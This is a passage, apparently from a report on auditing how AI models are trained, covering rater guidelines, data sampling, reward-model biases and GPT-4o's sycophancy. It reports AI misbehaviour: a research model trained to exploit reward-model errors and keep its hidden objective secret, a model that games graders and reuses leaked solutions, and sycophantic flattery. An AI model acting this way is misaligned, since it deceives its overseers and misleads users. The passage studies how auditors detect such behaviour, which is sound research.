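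### OpenAI's "Project Lily" and what raters do with their instructions

OpenAI's leaked guidelines are tamer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes instruction guides for the hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of what the user intends, helps accurately, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human-like.

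On sycophancy, the guides agree with the published Model Spec. Outsiders mainly learned from the leak how OpenAI puts the rule into practice. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. If someone shares a business plan, one rater may write "wants an honest assessment" and another "wants encouragement", and the two could then give a gushing answer quite different marks. Raters also have to decide where appropriate warmth ends and flattery begins. The guides are decent evidence that OpenAI was trying to reduce sycophancy, but, like the Model Spec in the case of GPT-4o, they don't show that it succeeded.

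All of this assumes that raters follow the guides. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed multiple contractors for having AI do their work. One contractor said they had seen this happen "all the time". OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check others' work. An internal document told these checkers not to rely on AI detection tools, and not to tell suspected contractors what had given them away, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, told Cox that it removes anyone it catches using AI this way. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

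How much damage does this do? Suppose the guidelines favor frank answers over flattering ones, and that honest raters pick the frank one 80% of the time. If 10% of raters choose at random and 5% do the opposite of what an honest rater would, the frank answer wins this often:

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.74

That is weaker than 80%, but the ratings still clearly favor frankness. (These shares are invented, as nobody has published real ones.) Contractors who let a chatbot choose may be a bigger problem. Random choices weaken every rule to a similar degree, while a chatbot's choices consistently favor certain kinds of answers. If many raters use the same chatbot and it favors long answers, the ratings will reward length even though no guideline mentions it.

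Honest raters can also fail to apply the guidelines correctly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union that campaigns on these issues co-wrote the report, so the sample may lean toward unhappy workers. Even so, a contractor with a few minutes per task seems unlikely to look up the right passage in a document as long as Meta's.

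An auditor should ask how the company trained its raters, how long they had for each task, how it checked their work and how many raters it removed. The auditor can also analyze the ratings statistically to see which rules the raters followed in practice.

### How instructions to automated graders differ

All the leaks described above concern instructions for people. That may be partly because thousands of contractors see a rater guideline and any of them can leak it, whereas a developer can keep instructions for automated graders within a small team. The public therefore probably knows more about the guidelines for human raters. The two kinds of instruction can overlap, though. CBS News describes developers writing detailed manuals that either human reviewers or AI systems use as a rubric for evaluating answers.

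An AI grader receives its instructions word for word every time it scores an answer, while a human rater may be working from a partial memory of guidelines read during onboarding. If the developer has saved the grader's inputs, an auditor can see exactly which text each score was based on, which is impossible with a human rater.

The grader still has to interpret that text. For example, if the criterion is "Does the answer tell the tenant that the rules vary by place?" and the answer suggests contacting a local tenants' association, one grader may pass it, reasoning that "local" implies the point, and another may fail it because it never mentions the rules. Words like "preachy" or "warm" leave even more room for disagreement. How a grader reads them depends on its training, which another company may have done.

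If a developer replaces an automated grader with a newer model but keeps the same instructions, the edit history of the instructions will show no change, although the new grader may reward different answers. The auditor therefore needs to record the grader's model, version and settings next to each version of the instructions. It also helps to know how the developer uses the grader's scores, because using them only to filter out the worst answers has a different effect from using them as the reward.

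An auditor can rerun an automated grader, which is a big advantage. Suppose the instructions include "Mark down empty praise". The auditor can write a flattering and a frank answer to the same question and have the grader score both, first with that sentence and then without it. If the frank answer leads by 3 points with the sentence and trails by 1 without it, the sentence shifts the gap by 4 points for this pair. If the lead is the same both times, the sentence has no effect on the gap, however prominent it is in the instructions. The auditor would have to repeat this over many questions, since a grader can react to the wording of a single answer, and would need the same grader model that the developer used in training.

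## Sampling and searching the fine-tuning data

An auditor can read 200 pages of guidelines in a few days, but nobody can read all the training data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read without a break. Most of that is presumably pre-training text. Fine-tuning data is far smaller but still too big to read in full. At a minute per example, the 939,344 examples in the Tülu 3 mix would take one person nearly eight years of full-time work. So the auditor has to read a sample, search for particular content, or have AI models read the data.

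### How much a random sample can miss

Suppose a company hands over a million fine-tuning examples, and in 250 of them the assistant praises a user's terrible plan. If the auditor picks one example at random, the chance that it is one of the 250 is p = 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.00025. The chance of missing them with a single pick is 1 − p, and the chance of missing them with all of m picks is (1 − p)^m. For a sample of 1,000:

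(1 − 0.00025)^1,000 ≈ 0.78

An auditor who reads 1,000 examples therefore has a 78% chance of seeing none of the 250. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the sample has to be large enough to bring (1 − p)^m down to 0.05:

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00025) ≈ 12,000

That is about 200 hours of reading. The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. What matters is how common the pattern is:

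| Share of examples with the pattern | Chance that a sample of 1,000 misses it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Less than 0.01% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3,000 |
| 0.025% | 78% | 12,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 30,000 |

Seeing one example may not be enough, because a single flattering answer could have come from a careless contractor. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three of the 250, the auditor needs a larger sample of about 25,000. These figures also assume that the auditor recognizes the pattern every time, and that the company supplied the whole dataset or a representative sample of it.

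A random sample is much better for measuring common habits than for ruling out rare ones. If an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen examples and finds no flattery, the 95% upper limit on its share of the dataset is about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. A dataset of a million examples could still contain up to about 3,000 flattering answers. If 30% of the answers in the same sample end by offering more help, the true figure is probably within three percentage points of that.

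The auditor can sometimes improve the odds by stratifying, or taking a set number of examples from each source, such as each contractor or older dataset. Say the million examples come from 20 sources: 19 with 5,000 examples each and one with the remaining 905,000. The auditor reads 50 from each, again 1,000 in total. If all 250 flattering answers came from one of the small sources, they make up 5% of it, and the chance of missing them drops from 78% to about 8%. But if they all came from the large source, the chance of missing them rises to almost 99%, because the auditor has read only 50 of its examples. It's probably best to take both a stratified sample and a simple random one. Stratifying requires the company to have kept accurate records of where each example came from.

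### Four teams and a hidden objective

The fullest public test of whether training data helps an auditor is a blind experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how one group of researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four teams tried to identify it.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, or marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They had an AI model write blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and other documents that treated the errors as real and credited their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. After training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, they used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of the errors. One of the 47 was penalizing any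 admission that training flaws affect a model's behavior. The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret under hostile questioning.

The researchers held back the other five errors as a check. The later training did not deliberately teach the model to exploit these errors, but the model exploited them anyway, for example by ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, the model's use of the five errors barely rose, from 17% to 20%. So the original model had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

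An auditor who reads only the fine-tuning data would not find the explanation for either habit. The roughly 70,000 fine-tuning examples showed the model putting chocolate in odd recipes, but none showed it adding the extra verse. The researchers had put the documents that explained both habits into 4.5 million sequences of ordinary pre-training text, at a rate of about 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 sequences would miss them 90% of the time.

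Three teams got all of this data, along with the model's weights and about 10,000 high-scoring answers from reinforcement learning. The fourth team could only query the model. After a period of open exploration, the researchers planned to tell each team about the extra verses and ask for the cause and a list of related behaviors. To win, a team had to trace the verses to errors in the reward model and identify more than 90% of those errors.

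| Team | Access | What led the team to the documents | Researcher-hours until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and data | Examining the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Examining internal activity and prompting the model to reveal secrets | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but used only queries and data | Prompting the model to reveal secrets, then keyword searches | 10 |
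| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features. Auditors interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. One member of Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and spent 90 minutes going through almost 200 active features before finding one for reward-model errors. The organizers had planned a single team with access to sparse autoencoders, but they then split it in two so that the other members could continue without knowing the answer.

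Team 2 began with the model's strange habit of changing the subject, such as to recommend a film. The team followed a related feature to fine-tuning examples in which the researchers had accidentally left the markers of a hidden scratchpad. Only 44 of the 70,000 examples contained these markers, so a random sample of 1,000 would have missed them all about 53% of the time. When the team started the model's answers with such a marker, the model showed other odd behaviors. The team then listed these behaviors in a prompt, and one of the most active features was about reward-model errors.

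Team 3 was not allowed to use sparse autoencoders. It wrote the opening of an answer, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue from there hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models or an Oxford study, which gave the team good keywords to search for. Before trying them, the team found the documents through a lucky search for "Carlos Mendoza", a made-up name that the AI writing the documents had used repeatedly. Marks and colleagues don't think the luck changed the outcome, because the team was about to search for the keywords from the continuations.

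Once a team had found the documents, it could identify the remaining errors by searching the data or asking the model about them. Team 4 never found the documents and identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviors.

In a blog post also called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the researchers wrote that access to training data "proved crucial" and noted that only Team 4, which lacked it, failed. But Team 4 also lacked the weights, so comparing it with Teams 1 and 2 can't show which kind of access mattered. Team 3 is a better comparison because it had the weights but only queried the model, so the important thing it used that Team 4 lacked was the data. This is decent evidence that the data helped, but it compares only two teams. Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic and may have known less about how the company trains its models.

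The data wasn't strictly necessary, because anyone who asked the model about the Oxford study could get it to describe all the errors. But Team 4 didn't know the study existed. The team also couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd habit into the model directly. The fine-tuning data would have helped rule this out, because it looked like normal chat and didn't demonstrate all the habits.

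The experiment was probably easier than a real audit for auditors who had the data. Its documents described the errors in plain words and were stored next to one another, so an auditor who found one would find several. A real model's objective might never appear in writing. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with hidden behaviors. With its best tool, the agent identified the behavior in 58% of runs overall, but in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The other models had learned from demonstrations, which make up most fine-tuning data. None of the agent's tools searched training data, so these results are only indirect evidence about searching.

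Team 3's approach also relied on the model revealing hidden information. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment's model from a version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never mentioned reward-model errors, even when the questioner wrote the beginning of its answers. An auditor of that model would need another source for the keywords. The replication's training data is public, so other auditors can practice on it.

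### Searching by keyword, by meaning and by topic

After the experiment, Marks and colleagues tested how well simpler searches would have worked. A keyword search returns every document that contains certain words. A semantic search uses a small model to turn each document and the auditor's query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then ranks the documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's.

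The table gives the share of keyword results that were planted documents and the position of the first planted document in the semantic search results. The exact wording of the two searches sometimes differed.

| Subject of the search | Planted share of keyword results | Position of first planted document in semantic search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models | 1 in 2 | 6 |
| Numbers with unnecessary decimal places | 1 in 47 | 1 |
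| Numbers in brackets after chemical elements | Less than 1 in 400 | 1 |
| Film recommendations | Less than 1 in 400 | 32 |
| Extra verses about the poem | Less than 1 in 400 | Search failed |

A good search greatly improves the odds of finding planted documents. If half the results are planted, an auditor who reads five at random has only a 3% chance of missing them all. But the auditor has to know what to search for. Someone who suspected political bias and searched for the names of parties would probably have read thousands of results without finding a planted document. Reading a random sample would have been better, because every document has a chance of being included.

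Semantic search depends less on exact wording, and the film search shows how much that can help. But it did badly when the query was an example of the behavior rather than a description of it. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe and used the recipe as a query would get more recipes, because the planted documents were about AI models. Examining the model's internal features still worked in such cases. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, AI agents repeated the same experiment, and both semantic search and interpretability tools (which examine a model's internals) were key to their success.

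Ordinary fine-tuning data probably has the opposite problem. The examples demonstrate a behavior without describing it, so a search for "the assistant flatters the user" could return conversations about flattery but miss the flattering answers. The auditor would do better to write a few flattering answers and search with those as well, but the results may still match the subject of the answers rather than their tone.

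Clustering lets an auditor explore the data without a query. Software groups documents with similar embeddings, and an AI model names each group after reading a few members. When Marks and colleagues made 200 clusters, none was about the planted documents. With 1,000 clusters, one was named "Research documenting systematic biases in AI reward model preferences". Finding one suspicious name among 1,000 is about ten times easier than finding one document among 10,000, but the auditor still has to recognize the name as suspicious. Clusters also tend to follow subject matter, so flattering answers about business plans, poems and job applications would probably end up in three different clusters, none named after flattery.

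### Having AI models read everything

An AI model can read far more than a person can, so the auditor can have one read the whole dataset. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried this on a related problem, customers uploading fine-tuning data that removes a model's safeguards. They gave an AI agent eight harmful datasets and five harmless ones, along with the models before and after training. Only 1% of the examples in one of the harmful datasets were harmful.

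The agent could open single examples, but its investigations lasted only about 20 steps. Even if it had read an example at every step, it would have missed a pattern in 1% of the data 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). The researchers therefore added recursive summaries, in which one set of AI models summarized the dataset in chunks and another model summarized the summaries. This led the agent to the harmful 1%.

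Across all the datasets, the gain from summaries depends on how many false alarms the auditor will accept:

| What the agent could use | Harmful datasets detected at 1% false alarms | Harmful datasets detected at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single examples and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus summaries | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The results at a 1% false-alarm rate are imprecise because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless datasets, which allows just one false alarm. Another combination of tools that included summaries detected only 4.2% at that rate, but 59.5% at a 5% rate. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models would presumably do better.

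A summary can still leave out something important. If one answer in a chunk of 100 is flattering, the AI may well describe the chunk only as "business advice". It can also miss a slight tendency that runs through thousands of answers, because none of them looks strange alone. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) deals with harmless-looking data that changes a model in unexpected ways.

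People therefore need to check the summaries against the original examples. Reading only the examples the AI flagged will reveal its false alarms but not its misses, so the auditor also has to read a random sample of those it didn't flag. If 300 unflagged examples are all clean, the AI could still have missed a pattern in up to 1% of all the unflagged examples, which is almost 10,000 in a dataset of a million. It takes less work to add 100 flattering answers to a copy of the dataset and count how many the AI reports. If it reports 60, it would probably miss at least 40% of the flattering answers that were already in the dataset, since those are likely to be less obvious.

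### Anthropic's review of training for Claude Opus 4.8

Developers also use recursive summaries to review their own records. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a "training data review" that sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the model's reinforcement learning. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, summarized the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

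The main finding was that Opus 4.8 speculated about graders more than earlier models had. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, it reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked out the scoring formula and optimized for that, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The review also found that the model recovered solutions accidentally left in its training environments, for instance in code version history. Anthropic saw no sign that the model had unexpected coherent goals.

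A person reading 1,000 random transcripts would have found one case of the speculation on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. In, say, 300,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.1% means 300 cases, give or take about 35 by chance. How well Opus 4.7 recognized such cases matters much more than this sampling error. If it caught only half of them and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.2%. Anthropic compared the finding with what it had "anecdotally found" in earlier models, so the size of the increase is unknown.

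Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, because it may mean that the model prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic did not see more bad behavior in its tests as a result, but this is limited reassurance because none of the tests looked specifically for a model gaming its training. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, pointed this out when Anthropic asked it to check a draft of the assessment. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of such gaming.

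Despite its name, the review examined what the model did during training, not the examples it learned to imitate or the preference data. An auditor reading any training transcripts would also need to see the rewards. If guessing what the grader wanted earned higher rewards than doing the task properly, training encouraged the guessing, whether or not Anthropic wanted it.

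## Measuring what preference data and reward models favor

An auditor who has the preference data, or better still the reward model, can partly determine whether training encouraged a habit such as flattery by estimating how much an answer gains from agreeing with the user and how much from being right. The rater guidelines don't include these figures, and the raters themselves may not know them.

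### From comparisons to coefficients

Reward models usually rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. In the tenant's deposit example, the reward model scored the careful answer at 1.7 and the blunt one at −0.4, so it predicts that raters would choose the careful answer σ(2.1) ≈ 89% of the time. Adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions, so comparing raw scores from two different reward models is pointless.

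To find out what raters reward, the auditor can treat the score as a sum of features:

r = b₁ × (agrees with the user) + b₂ × (is accurate) + b₃ × (length)

People or an AI model label both answers in each comparison for these features. A logistic regression then finds the coefficients that best predict which answer the raters chose. If the coefficient on "agrees with the user" is 0.4, raters choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one that doesn't agree σ(0.4) ≈ 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 such comparisons and about 3 points with 1,000. With only 100, a 60% result is barely distinguishable from chance.

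A coefficient is informative mainly in comparison with the others. If agreement with the user has a coefficient of 0.4 and accuracy has a coefficient of 1.0, raters reward both, but they choose a wrong answer that agrees with the user over an accurate, frank one only σ(0.4 − 1.0) ≈ 35% of the time.

Length can easily produce a false result. Suppose raters don't care about flattery at all but choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and the flattering answer is the longer one in 80% of the pairs. Flattering answers then win this often:

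0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59

An auditor who left length out of the regression would find a coefficient of almost 0.4 on flattery. Including length solves the problem here because the flattering answer is shorter in some pairs, and those pairs show whether raters favor flattery or length. If flattering answers were always longer, no analysis of the comparisons could separate the two. Warmth, bullet points and a confident tone can cause the same problem, and the auditor can only control for features they have measured.

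*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not names early in the alphabet, but the standard model treats both reasons as equally plausible. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choices, condensed these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and fitted people's preferences using only those. In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, this improved predictions of new choices, and letting people correct the inferred reasons improved them further. An auditor usually can't question the raters, but can ask whether the developer recorded their reasons. Named reasons may still leave out a lot, since the dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, compared with 14–17%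 for the other topics.

### What researchers found in seven preference datasets

In early studies, researchers chose in advance which features of answers to test, so they could find only the preferences they had thought to look for. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities and found that raters were still more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could magnify such a bias.

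In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find the features. They turned each answer into an embedding and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's to get a numerical record of how the two differed. They then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that two of the auditing teams used on a model's internal activity, to break these differences down into 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the answers differed. Another model tested each description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the descriptions that failed. Finally, they estimated each feature's effect on the raters' choices, controlling for length.

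They applied this to seven public datasets, including the Tülu 3 preference data. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of comparisons with the feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (votes on a chatbot comparison site) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
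| HH-RLHF (released by Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
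| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

Raters in Community Alignment rewarded optimism, which is probably the feature closest to flattery. Reddit users instead preferred answers that took a critical stance. A developer that mixes several datasets, as many do, may be training on contradictory preferences, and an auditor who analyzed only one of them could easily report the wrong direction of preference.

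The LMArena result on refusals is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues found that one chatbot had often correctly refused a toxic request while the other produced unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. They then trained a small reward model on the votes. It picked the right answer to just 8.9% of the safety questions in a benchmark where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the 1,000 votes in which this difference between the answers was strongest, it got 46.2%, and its other scores hardly changed. This is much better evidence than a coefficient, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect on the reward model.

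The sustainability coefficient is poor evidence that the raters disliked environmentalism. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically center or left, and after reading the comparisons, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The coefficient may still be decent evidence of what a model would learn, because a model can pick up a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices. A reward model trained on this data might mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

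A missing preference can be just as misleading, because a dataset can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two answers. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but collected the answers differently. PRISM used 21 different models, whose answers varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model that was asked for diverse values, and its answers varied more in content. If no pair contains one flattering and one frank answer, the auditor learns nothing about flattery, however many comparisons the dataset contains. It's worth counting the pairs that differ on a trait before running any regression.

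The method also can't show how raters weigh agreement against accuracy, which is what an auditor of flattery most wants to know, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. They did so because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted raters' choices with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they miss something that a reward model can learn. Averages also hide minority preferences. Community Alignment's raters strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

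An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has a language model write principles that would explain the raters' choices, then checks those principles by having AI annotators apply them. The output resembles a model specification, so an auditor could compare it with the published one. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that the older one missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena.

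### Scoring test answers with the reward model

An auditor with access to the reward model can write the replies to be scored instead of relying on the pairs the raters saw. To test for flattery, the auditor writes a flattering and a frank reply of the same length, accuracy and tone, and compares their scores. Matching the replies in this way removes much of the confounding. The test can also expose faults that the reward model acquired in training and that aren't obvious in the raters' comparisons. If the developer used direct preference optimization, there is no separate reward model to query, and the auditor has to rely on those comparisons.

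Shapira and colleagues ran such a test on public reward models. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Then they had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

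Their theory explains why even a small gap matters. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × r), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model flatters users 20% of the time, and flattering answers score 0.4 higher than frank ones. The share of flattering answers rises to 27% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 5. A gap of 0.4 means that flattering answers are preferred in only about 60% of comparisons, so even a slight preference can make flattery the model's usual behavior.

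The average gap can even point the wrong way. Imagine that a user holds a false belief and that the model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing with it. Nine of them beat the correct answer in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is so reckless that it wins only 1%. Inverting the logistic function turns these win rates into score gaps of 0.41 and −4.60, so the average gap is:

(9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09

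Answers that agree with the user score slightly lower on average than answers that correct the user. But training with β = 1 makes the model agree more often, because it learns to stop giving the reckless answer and give the other nine instead. An auditor should look at the highest-scoring answers as well as the average score.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on matched answers and found biases in all of them. For each school math question, the researchers prepared a wrong answer, a correct one of about the same length, and a correct one nearly three times as long. An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones did the opposite and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length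 and apparently overcorrected. Someone who read only the curated comparisons might well have concluded that the length bias was gone.

The same study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking that answer fell by an average of 22.6%. If a company's specification calls for honesty about uncertainty, a test like this could show that the reward model discourages it. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, but this simple fix did not work for sycophancy.

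A more exhaustive approach is to score every possible answer, which is feasible if the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten public reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One model reassuringly put "love" and "wonder" near the top and "killers" and "massacres" near the bottom. But the researchers also found that reward models systematically gave low scores to terms for groups, including "Black people" and "Jews". They suspect this is an unintended effect of training models to be harmless, presumably because such terms often occur in abusive text. Rankings differed considerably even between models from the same developer, so an auditor needs the reward model that the company used. Movva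 and colleagues object that it is unclear whether results from this odd question extend to realistic prompts, which seems fair.

Auditors can also automate the search for suspicious features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposed reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and tested them on altered versions of the answers. After testing, six ways in which a model might exploit the scores remained. Further training on data targeting such weaknesses improved results on bias tests for all three reward models in the study, which suggests that at least some of the reasons were real.

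### The reward signals behind GPT-4o's sycophancy

Commercial developers usually combine several rewards, so testing one reward model may not be enough. The best-documented case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its account of the update, OpenAI describes scoring answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec, and liked by users. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

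Besides the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. Each of these had looked beneficial alone, but it's easy to see how they could cause sycophancy together. Suppose a frank answer leads a flattering one by 1.0 point, and three changes each cut the lead by 0.4. With any one of them, the frank answer still leads by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account doesn't include the real ones.)

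The resulting model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company didn't explicitly ask its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone. The company's safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include this work.

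The trial with a small number of users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to get more favorable clicks. A good result on that measure was likely whether or not the model had improved. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

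An inspector with access to the reward signals could have run three useful checks before the release. The simplest was to compare the old and new lists of signals and notice that clicks had been added. The second was to run a regression to see whether agreeing answers earned more clicks. The third was to score matched flattering and frank answers with the old and new combinations of rewards. This last check would have been the most informative, since it could catch changes that were harmless separately but harmful together. It probably wouldn't have caught everything, because OpenAI saw memory worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases, and short test prompts don't include a user's history.

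Shapira and colleagues conjecture that agreement gets a bigger advantage when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is more likely to share the mistake in the prompt. This is another reason to be suspicious of thumbs-up clicks, since users nearly always judge answers to their own questions. The researchers haven't tested the conjecture, but an inspector could do so by having independent raters judge a sample of the same answers.

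### Whether ratings express anyone's intention

OpenAI evidently didn't want a sycophantic model, and a user who clicked thumbs-up was reacting to one answer, not saying how ChatGPT should treat everyone. Paid raters' choices are more closely tied to the developer's intentions, because the developer tells them what to look for. If the comparisons and the guidelines both favor frank answers, the auditor has good evidence that the company wanted frankness. If the comparisons favor flattery and the guidelines don't mention it, the auditor can report that the company rewarded flattery, but not that it meant to.

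Some ratings may not express the rater's own preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in which people scored answers or prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version as 0. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings.

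The less consistent raters also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Random inconsistencies would mostly weaken the results rather than shift them in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of a bias toward permissiveness. Another explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The comparison of wordings also used only seven pairs of prompts. Both datasets use scores, which are often harder to give than a choice between two answers. The paper accepts that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences, especially when the answers clearly differ in quality. It leaves open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

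A developer can check this fairly cheaply by giving raters some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. A rater who chooses at random will make the same choice again about half the time, so if raters reverse 15% of their choices, roughly 30% of the choices may be random. The auditor needs to know which ratings came from the same person, but a code for each rater is enough, so the developer doesn't have to share raters' identities, which are personal data.

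Stress or distress might also change what raters reward, though so far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* and suggest that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect if many raters work under the same conditions. In their preference formula, each score depends on the rater's state, and the reward model learns an average across states. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer over a frank one 50% of the time and exhausted raters do so 65% of the time. If exhausted raters supply 40% of the ratings, the soothing answer wins 56% overall, and a dataset ten times larger would only give a more precise estimate of that figure.

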